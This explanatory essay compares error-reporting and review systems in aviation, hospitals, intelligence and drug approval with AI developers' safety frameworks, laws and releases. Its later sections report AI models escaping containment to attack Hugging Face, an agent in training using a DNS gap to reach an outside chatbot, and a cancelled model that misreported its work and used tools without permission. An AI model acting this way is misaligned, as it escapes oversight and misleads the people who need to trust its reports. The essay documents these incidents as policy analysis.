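Confidential error reporting, with limited immunity for the people who report, comes closest to both protecting people and improving judgment. Hospital programmes for admitting mistakes early also protect staff without raising legal costs, but researchers have not shown that they make patients safer. Scoring analysts' forecasts and letting independent reviewers stop a project could improve decisions too, though both have drawbacks.

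### Confessing to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme the following April. It soon had NASA receive the reports instead, reasoning that more people would come forward if they weren't reporting to the regulator. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a report of a hazard or a mistake. NASA's staff pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached, and remove identifying details from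 all the others. They date-stamp the slip that identifies the reporter, return it and keep no copy. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let its analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

People who can learn from the mistake get an account of it, but only the person who made the report has the returned slip proving they submitted it.

The FAA does not use these reports to punish anyone, but it may learn of a mistake in another way, perhaps from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong height. Even if it then finds that the pilot broke the rules, it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she produces her slip and meets four conditions. She must have reported the event within 10 days, she must have broken the rules inadvertently, the FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years, and the event must not have involved a crime, an accident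 or evidence that she is unqualified.

Suppose a pilot counts a suspension as a loss of 100, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the FAA will hear about her mistake. Her expected loss from staying silent is 10, while a report to NASA takes half an hour, a loss of perhaps 1, so even a selfish pilot will report. But if nobody else noticed the mistake and there is only a 1 in 200 chance that the FAA will hear about it, protection is worth just 0.5 to her, which is less than the effort of reporting. The system therefore depends on goodwill for the mistakes that only the reporter knows about.

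Pilots, controllers and others have sent in well over a million reports, and the FAA says that NASA has never breached their confidentiality. The reports do reveal hazards, but they help only if somebody acts on them. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, a captain used the system to complain that the aircraft's manual was almost criminally inadequate, yet airlines kept flying the MAX until the second crash. Nobody can say how many accidents the system has prevented, since flying was becoming safer for many other reasons. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may reflect either more danger or a greater willingness to report it.

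Immunity can also shield negligence. NASA doesn't keep the names of people who report, so its analysts cannot notice when one careless pilot sends many reports. The FAA accepts this to get information it would otherwise lack, and limits the problem by excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders. When the FAA moved to narrow the immunity in 1979, opponents told a congressional committee that this would be a return to ignorance, but people went on reporting. The exclusion of accidents matters more for blame avoidance, because the waiver protects people over events that ended without disaster but not after an accident, when they have the most blame to fear.

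### Hospitals that admit mistakes

In July 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting fault and offering compensation whenever its own investigation found that a medical error had harmed a patient. If the investigators find no error, the health system explains their finding and fights any lawsuit. It usually settles in its own name, so individual doctors are rarely listed in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals consult before hiring.

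Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007 and found that lawsuits and liability costs fell after the program began. Many doctors and risk managers had expected disclosure to invite lawsuits, and one group of researchers had predicted that it might raise costs.

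| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits and stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
| Patients compensated per year | 53 | 32 |

Total liability costs fell by 59 per cent relative to the hospital's revenue. Staff also reported far more incidents to the hospital's risk managers, 15,650 in the 2008 financial year compared with 2,660 in the year before the programme began. Reports had been rising since a low of 360 in 1998, so the programme can't explain all of the increase. Still, linking the reports to a policy of disclosure evidently did not scare staff out of reporting.

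Kachalia and colleagues could not show that the programme caused the fall in claims, because they had no comparison hospitals. Michigan had capped some damages in 1994 and required patients to give six months' notice before suing, and claims were falling across the state in the programme's early years. The hospital's claim rate fell to 64 per cent of its earlier level. If claims at similar hospitals fell by a quarter over the same period, the programme could account for a fall of only about 15 per cent (0.64 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.85). The timing does suggest that the programme had some effect, because the hospital's rate had been flat for the six years before it started and then began to fall.

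The fall in the number of patients compensated is harder to interpret. It could mean that fewer patients came to harm, or that an honest explanation satisfied people who would otherwise have sued. It could also mean that some injured patients accepted the hospital's account and went without money they deserved. The researchers could not tell which claims began with a disclosure by the hospital.

Later studies included more hospitals. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, followed a similar programme in Massachusetts. Only 5 per cent of the events it handled led to claims or lawsuits, and 91 per cent did not meet the criteria for compensation. According to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead to increase in lawsuits*, the study covered 989 events at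 six hospitals. The median payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits nationally. That comparison makes the programme look better than it should, because patients who sue and win have probably suffered worse injuries on average.

The best test so far is *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), which compared four Massachusetts hospitals with similar ones that had no programme. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, other trends did not change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse. Michigan's large gains may therefore not be typical, but the fear that honesty would be ruinous looks mistaken. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* (Schultz, Zhou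 and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims against doctors, including programmes like these. Fourteen were before-and-after studies without a comparison group, and the reviewers called the evidence very weak.

Fewer lawsuits do not necessarily mean safer care, and Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims* reports experts' view that the link to safety still needs proof. The argument for a link is that investigators ask better questions when they are not preparing a defence. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, illustrate this with a hypothetical patient who has a surgical sponge left inside him although the operating team recorded the count as correct. The hospital first plans a revised counting policy, retraining and six months of audits.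 Then the patient repeats something the surgeon told him, and the managers learn that the surgeon had bullied the nurses and refused to let them recount. A purely procedural response would have added paperwork without addressing the surgeon's behaviour. The example is plausible, though Boothman is not a neutral source, since he helped build Michigan's programme and now works as a consultant.

When a hospital investigates itself, it decides whether it made a mistake, and a patient without a lawyer may struggle to challenge the decision. Keeping doctors' names off settlements makes it easier for them to be candid, but it may also hide a dangerous doctor's history from the next employer. Michigan keeps each staff member's full claims history, but this helps only if its managers act on it.

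Disclosure programmes could become a formality. In *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) report that the American government's Medicare agency now requires hospitals to state whether they have such a programme and measure its progress. They add that few organisations run one reliably, and that legal mandates risk encouraging hospitals to do only what compliance requires.

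### Keeping score

Hospitals and airlines can learn from errors because they usually know when they have made one. Intelligence agencies often can't tell, because their forecasts are too vague to be proved wrong. Tetlock and Mellers give an invented but typical forecast that the North Korean regime will quite likely continue its threats, but that a new leader might become either more hostile or more conciliatory. An analyst who wrote this could claim to have been right after almost anything, including a nuclear attack or economic reform.

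One proposal has three steps. Agencies and politicians of both parties would first agree, in closed meetings, that blaming analysts with hindsight makes intelligence worse. Agencies would then state forecasts as numerical probabilities, score them over many questions, and use the scores to test their own training, hiring and standards. For example, they could check whether the analysts whom managers rate highly for method are more accurate. Finally, agencies would invite their critics to take part and have rival camps compete to make accurate predictions.

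The last step draws on adversarial collaboration, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed for scientific disputes, in which opponents agree beforehand on a test that could change their minds. Suppose one camp is 90 per cent confident that China's aims are defensive, while the other thinks China is expansionist. They might agree that the first camp should lower its confidence to 75 per cent if the Chinese navy seizes disputed islands more aggressively than that camp expects. Without such an agreement, either side could explain away whatever happened.

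Scoring forecasts against outcomes would protect good analysts as well as expose bad ones. If an analyst gave each of 50 events a 20 per cent chance and ten occurred, including a nuclear test she is blamed for missing, she could show an inquiry that these events happened as often as she had forecast, which she could not show with a completed matrix.

Agencies nevertheless have good reasons to resist. Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge that an agency might get blame rather than credit for its honesty about mistakes, that prediction markets might outperform its analysts, and that critics might win many of the contests. Policymakers could then stop listening to it. While politicians keep punishing unlucky forecasts, no agency gains by being the first to publish clear ones. Officials give other reasons, such as that numbers imply too much rigour or that unique events have no probabilities. Tetlock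 and Mellers reply that the numbers are meant to reveal how imprecise the agencies' knowledge is.

Politicians may not want the scores either. Agencies would have to ask them how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one attack on an American city, and few would want to answer publicly. Penalising misses more heavily than false alarms can also distort the forecasts. Suppose an analyst believes the chance of an attack is *p* and reports *q*, and a miss counts *k* times as much as a false alarm. Her expected penalty, *kp*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², is lowest when *q* = *kp* ÷ (*kp* + 1 − *p*). If misses count five times as much, an analyst who believes the chance is 10 per cent minimises her expected penalty by reporting 36 per cent. It would be safer to penalise both errors equally and let politicians apply their own weights when they decide what to do.

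Analysts and managers can also game the scores. Tetlock and Mellers note that anyone can accurately predict whether it will rain in Phoenix on a summer day by always saying no. An analyst who averages 0.40 on ten hard questions (lower is better) can add thirty questions that easy, score 0.02 on each, and bring her average down to 0.115. Managers could reclassify errors as "almost right", and analysts competing for the best score might withhold information from each other. Comparing people only on questions they have all answered would stop them from improving their averages with easy questions, and scoring analysts as teams would give them less reason to withhold information.

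The measurement step has made the most progress, mainly outside the agencies. The forecasting tournament scored people on a large scale, and judging their process as well as their accuracy did not make individuals noticeably less accurate. The classified prediction market showed that agencies can also score forecasts on their own questions, though the evaluation programmes RAND's researchers examined did not do so. There is little sign of the political truce, and accuracy scores played no visible part in the recent disputes over the 2016 election assessment and the 19 withdrawn reports.

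### A reviewer who could wait

In September 1960 the American drug company William S. Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the evidence of safety incomplete and sent the application back, which restarted the 60-day period. She did this repeatedly for more than a year while the company complained to her superiors. She first asked about reports of nerve damage in Britain, then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

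In November 1961 doctors in West Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, including some whose mothers had taken samples that Merrell gave to doctors for trials. Canada, which approved the drug, had more than 100 affected children in a population about a tenth the size. This comparison gives unusually clear evidence of what would have happened in the United States without the FDA's review.

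Kelsey did not work for Merrell, and she did not have to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, whereas Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that Challenger would fail. An incomplete application was enough for her to stop the review clock. But her main worry for much of the review was nerve damage, and she could not have known about the birth defects. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. If the drug had proved harmless, people might have remembered her, if at all, as an obstructive official, even though her reasoning would have been just as good.

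The main difficulty is that such reviewers can expect more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful. Suppose a new drug has a 95 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives in the next year and a 5 per cent chance of causing 5,000 deaths. Approving it now would save 950 − 250 = 700 lives on average. But a reviewer who fears blame only for deaths the drug causes will ask for another year of tests, since the patients who die waiting will probably never know that she could have helped them.

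The opposite danger is that reviewers come to depend on the companies they review, as Boeing's in-house representatives did. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, and in return the FDA has agreed to target dates for its decisions. The fees paid for more staff and shortened the wait for useful drugs, but they also make the reviewers' budget depend partly on companies whose applications they may have to refuse.

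## What must AI developers write down, and what legal weight does it carry?

California law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and a risk report with each new model, and the state can fine them for breaking their own framework. The law does not require approval before release, so a developer can publish its risk report on the day it releases the model. Merrell, by contrast, could not sell thalidomide in the United States while Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, was still asking questions about it.

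Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, made such frameworks compulsory. The major developers were already writing them voluntarily, but legislators thought some companies were disclosing too little.

### The documents

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it will test its most capable models and what it will do when they reach danger levels that the developer itself has set. California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI laws, lists ten subjects that these large developers must cover in their frameworks. For example, they must explain how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they use outside assessors,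 and how they manage the risks of models that only their own staff use.

Legislators defined catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped human control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

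| Document | When a large developer must produce it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review every year; publish any major change, with reasons, within 30 days | Anyone |
| Report on a new model | On or before the day of release | Anyone |
| Summary of risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | State emergency officials |
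| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State officials, or the police in an emergency |

Developers can include the report on a new model in its system card, a longer document about the model's abilities and limits. They have to summarise their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to publish the full assessments or make a safety case like the one the Nimrod's manufacturer had to produce. They may also remove trade secrets and details that would weaken security, provided they describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years.

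The public cannot use California's records law to obtain incident reports or the summaries about internal use. From 2027, state officials will publish a yearly account of incidents without naming the companies.

### One model's paperwork

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company assessed the model. OpenAI wrote both of the main documents, including its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which ranks models by danger. Chief executive Sam Altman said this was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. For such models, the framework requires safeguards against the AI deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

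OpenAI did not think it needed those safeguards, explaining in the model's system card that they applied only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods. It had no definitive test for that ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model lacked the ability.

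The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the system card had clarified it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. Even if OpenAI had always intended the meaning given in the system card, it explained this only when it released the model that benefited from it. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating.

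The documents let outsiders compare OpenAI's promise with what the company did, which would have been much harder if it had kept its framework private. But OpenAI only had to publish summaries of its tests, so outsiders could check the wording of the promise more easily than the judgment that the model lacked autonomy.

### What a broken promise costs

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, failing to produce a required document, failing to report an incident, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. Only the attorney general can sue. A developer can defend a false statement by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. That defence does not cover breaking the framework, so arguing that the framework's wording is ambiguous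 matters most in those cases. SB 53 also bars smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but sets no fine for doing so.

A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. The company can also avoid the fine by weakening its framework and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. Still, a company that publicly weakens its promises has to explain itself to customers and journalists as well as to the state.

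Older laws may give a published assurance more weight. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In November he sued. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and close monitoring. Its caption cites state laws on unfair competition and nuisance but not SB 53.

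SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and property damage counts only on the scale of a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether these agents met that test.

SB 53's protections for employees may be more useful than its fines. Staff who work on these risks can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and usually must share the reports it receives with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Thiokol's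 engineers had no comparable way to get their objections past their managers on the night before Challenger's launch.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments the following March that brought the act close to California's law.

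Developers will have to write much the same documents under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator must agree to any unusual schedule for their summaries about internal use. The office can pass reports to other government bodies, but the public cannot request them. Large developers will pay the office's costs, but unlike the drug regulator, the office does not approve products, so developers have less reason to press it for quick decisions.

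Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer that makes false statements or breaks its own framework will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The act does not let members of the public sue over violations, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe.

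Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all three laws. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might also challenge New York's in court. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the leading developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

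*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that goes further. It would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Officials with that power would be in a position closer to Kelsey's. The federal government already tests some models by agreement with their developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

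### Europe's code and the states' safe harbours

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories agree to write a safety framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. They publish summaries only where this would help people assess or reduce the risks, so officials can see much more than the public.

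The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission fine developers of these models from August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to developers who give officials misleading information. A company with revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. OpenAI (2025) told California's governor that it intended to sign the code and asked the state not to duplicate it.

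The code works a little like a safe harbour, because signatories can point to it as evidence that they meet the Act's requirements. Some American states have written explicit defences for companies that follow a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A 2025 Texas law protects a company from penalties if it follows such a framework and finds its own violation through an internal review. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave a similar defence to companies that also corrected the violation. Both laws mainly concern harms such as discrimination, not catastrophes.

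Safe harbours like these reward a company for looking for its own mistakes, which Michigan's hospital programme also encouraged. However, adopting a recognised framework on paper costs a company far less than running thorough reviews. The defence's effect on safety will depend on whether judges examine the reviews more closely than they have examined employers' procedures.

### The White House accord

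On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors should receive all their reports and make sure managers fix the problems.

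The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. By 31 December each company will form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies will also "aim to" have had a board committee review their compliance.

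Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. That deadline also comes a month before the company has to have the standards the auditor would check. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. These would help, because an auditor who can only compare a company with its own rules will find it hard to object to weak ones.

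These auditors will work for the companies they assess, as QinetiQ did when it advised on the Nimrod, and their reports will go to the board. The accord has no penalties, but the reports may still influence the board, because Delaware's rulings on oversight give directors legal reasons to receive safety reports and to act on bad ones.

Federal officials could also use the promises. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, helps lead the task force that oversees the accord. A company that announces controls it does not have might therefore be taking a legal risk, though the accord does not say so.

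### Why vague promises are cheap

Suppose a developer must choose between promising outside experts 30 days to test each model before release and promising "appropriate" outside testing. For one release in five, waiting 30 days would cost it $10 million in sales.

If breaking the precise promise costs only a $1 million fine, the developer will break it whenever waiting is expensive, and the promise will cost an average of $200,000 per release. If legal bills and lost customers raise the cost of breaking it to $15 million, the developer will wait, at an average cost of $2 million per release. The vague promise costs nothing in either case, because nobody can easily prove the developer broke it.

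Tougher enforcement therefore makes a precise promise more reliable but less attractive to the developer, who will make one only if customers, investors or officials value the precision at more than $2 million per release. Some probably do, since a hospital or a defence ministry buying an AI system has reasons to want specific assurances. Where they don't, somebody else has to write the details. New York's regulator will be able to make rules under the RAISE Act. The accord's signatories could also agree on precise common standards, though companies that write standards together may settle on what all of them already do.

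California's legislators defended mandatory disclosure by arguing that the public and the government need consistent information. Companies have challenged that reasoning in court over other AI laws. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI argued in December 2025 that a separate California law on training-data disclosure violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and destroyed trade secrets. The company also sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). The trade-secret argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets, but a company could still object to publishing its opinions about catastrophic risk.

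Legal scholars disagree more generally about how documents affect the companies that write them, though their arguments come from older industries. Krieger and colleagues object to judges who accept procedures without examining them. SB 53 partly answers this objection, because California can fine a developer for not following its framework as well as for not having one. However, the framework a developer follows may still be weak.

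Viscusi fears that companies will stop analysing dangers, and these laws would probably not reassure him. Pilots who report a mistake to NASA get anonymity and some immunity, whereas New York keeps an AI developer's incident report confidential from the public but doesn't protect the developer from fines. The office that receives the report must consider sending it to the attorney general, who can sue the company. Developers must report incidents or face a penalty, but the law gives them a reason to interpret the definition of an incident as narrowly as they can.

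## Do AI developers' risk reviews change what they release?

Risk reviews sometimes change what AI developers release. The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 after the model did badly in internal tests. More often, a review changes a model's release date or safeguards but doesn't stop its release. Developers write the reviews, set the thresholds and can revise both, so critics suspect the reviews are mainly meant to reassure regulators and courts.

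### Two views of the same documents

Supporters argue that a threshold written down in advance forces somebody to run the test and deal with the result. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies. Developers typically promise to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, to test models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities, and to test at set times. A safety team that wants to delay a launch can cite a rule its own executives approved, which is easier than arguing from unease. The launch director of the space shuttle Challenger testified that a written temperature limit would have stopped him from launching.

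Critics reply that the developer itself writes the policy, runs the tests and judges the results. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risks. The company's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The policies METR compared also include provisions for revising them.

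Some of the paperwork is openly for regulators. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's law and the European code. OpenAI added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and that some of its internal practices went beyond the law. Companies may separate legal documents from operating rules just to keep them organized, but the separation also lets them commit to less with regulators than they do internally.

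The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads system cards closely for a large audience. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of a system card from November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) said he had tried to skip the many things that "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong". He didn't call that material useless, and a careful safety case would also contain plenty of it.

### How Astra reached the market

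The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI never planned to release. No review before release could have caught it. OpenAI later deactivated that model, according to Fortune (2026).

After a review, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For models at that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*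 (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Monitoring models' behaviour increased the computing power used for the monitored work by roughly 20 per cent. The company said the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

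After a short delay, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after raising the alarm. By then it had confirmed the rating. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model, with suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI strengthened the protections against misuse and limited the first phase of the release to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of its model Mythos.

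Both camps can cite this episode. A written threshold led to pauses, tighter isolation, more monitoring and a staged launch, so the review was more than paperwork. But OpenAI's top danger rating did not keep the model off the market for even a month. The framework committed OpenAI to sufficient safeguards, not to withholding the model, and OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient.

Anthropic had taken a different position that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Either company could have been right about its own models, but outsiders had little way to tell. Both were also preparing to list on the stock market, where investors might reward speed or caution.

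On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced new monitoring, an agent in training found a gap in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this alert was top-priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

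OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It has built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is useful, but most of the delay in September probably came from people deciding whether to give such an order.

### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal's report, as relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Journal's reporter, Zeff, called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

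Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Some coverage was more dramatic, such as the headline of Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI itself said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

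This case is the best evidence that a developer's testing can stop a launch. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. The launch was days or weeks away, and no regulator had to approve it.

This case is weaker evidence that a review would stop a product a company badly needed to sell. OpenAI already had a strong model on the market, GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. NASA similarly had another company's capsule when it sent Starliner home empty. A model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product that customers would have complained about. Jain's explanation compared the model with its predecessor and did not mention a danger level in the framework. So the tests, and the staff who took them seriously, seem to have mattered more than the formal thresholds.

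Seven weeks later OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the model it released instead and includes a section on a test for deception. The cancellation therefore set OpenAI back by weeks rather than by a generation of models.

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued there that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This would move the review to the stage at which models escaped in July and September. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. (The Nimrod's safety case suggests that aviation doesn't always manage it either.)

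In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, but a few days later its spokesperson told Axios only that they could. Reviews that influenced decisions would probably slow releases, but a company delayed by ordinary technical problems might also attribute the delay to its safety rules.

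OpenAI gave up less in an earlier delay. In July 2025 it postponed releasing a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone could download. Altman's reason, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), was that OpenAI could not take the weights back after releasing them. It released the model the following month.

### Thin testing, late reports and looser rules

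Other releases have left little time for risk review. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had about a week to safety-test GPT-4o before its launch that May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams.

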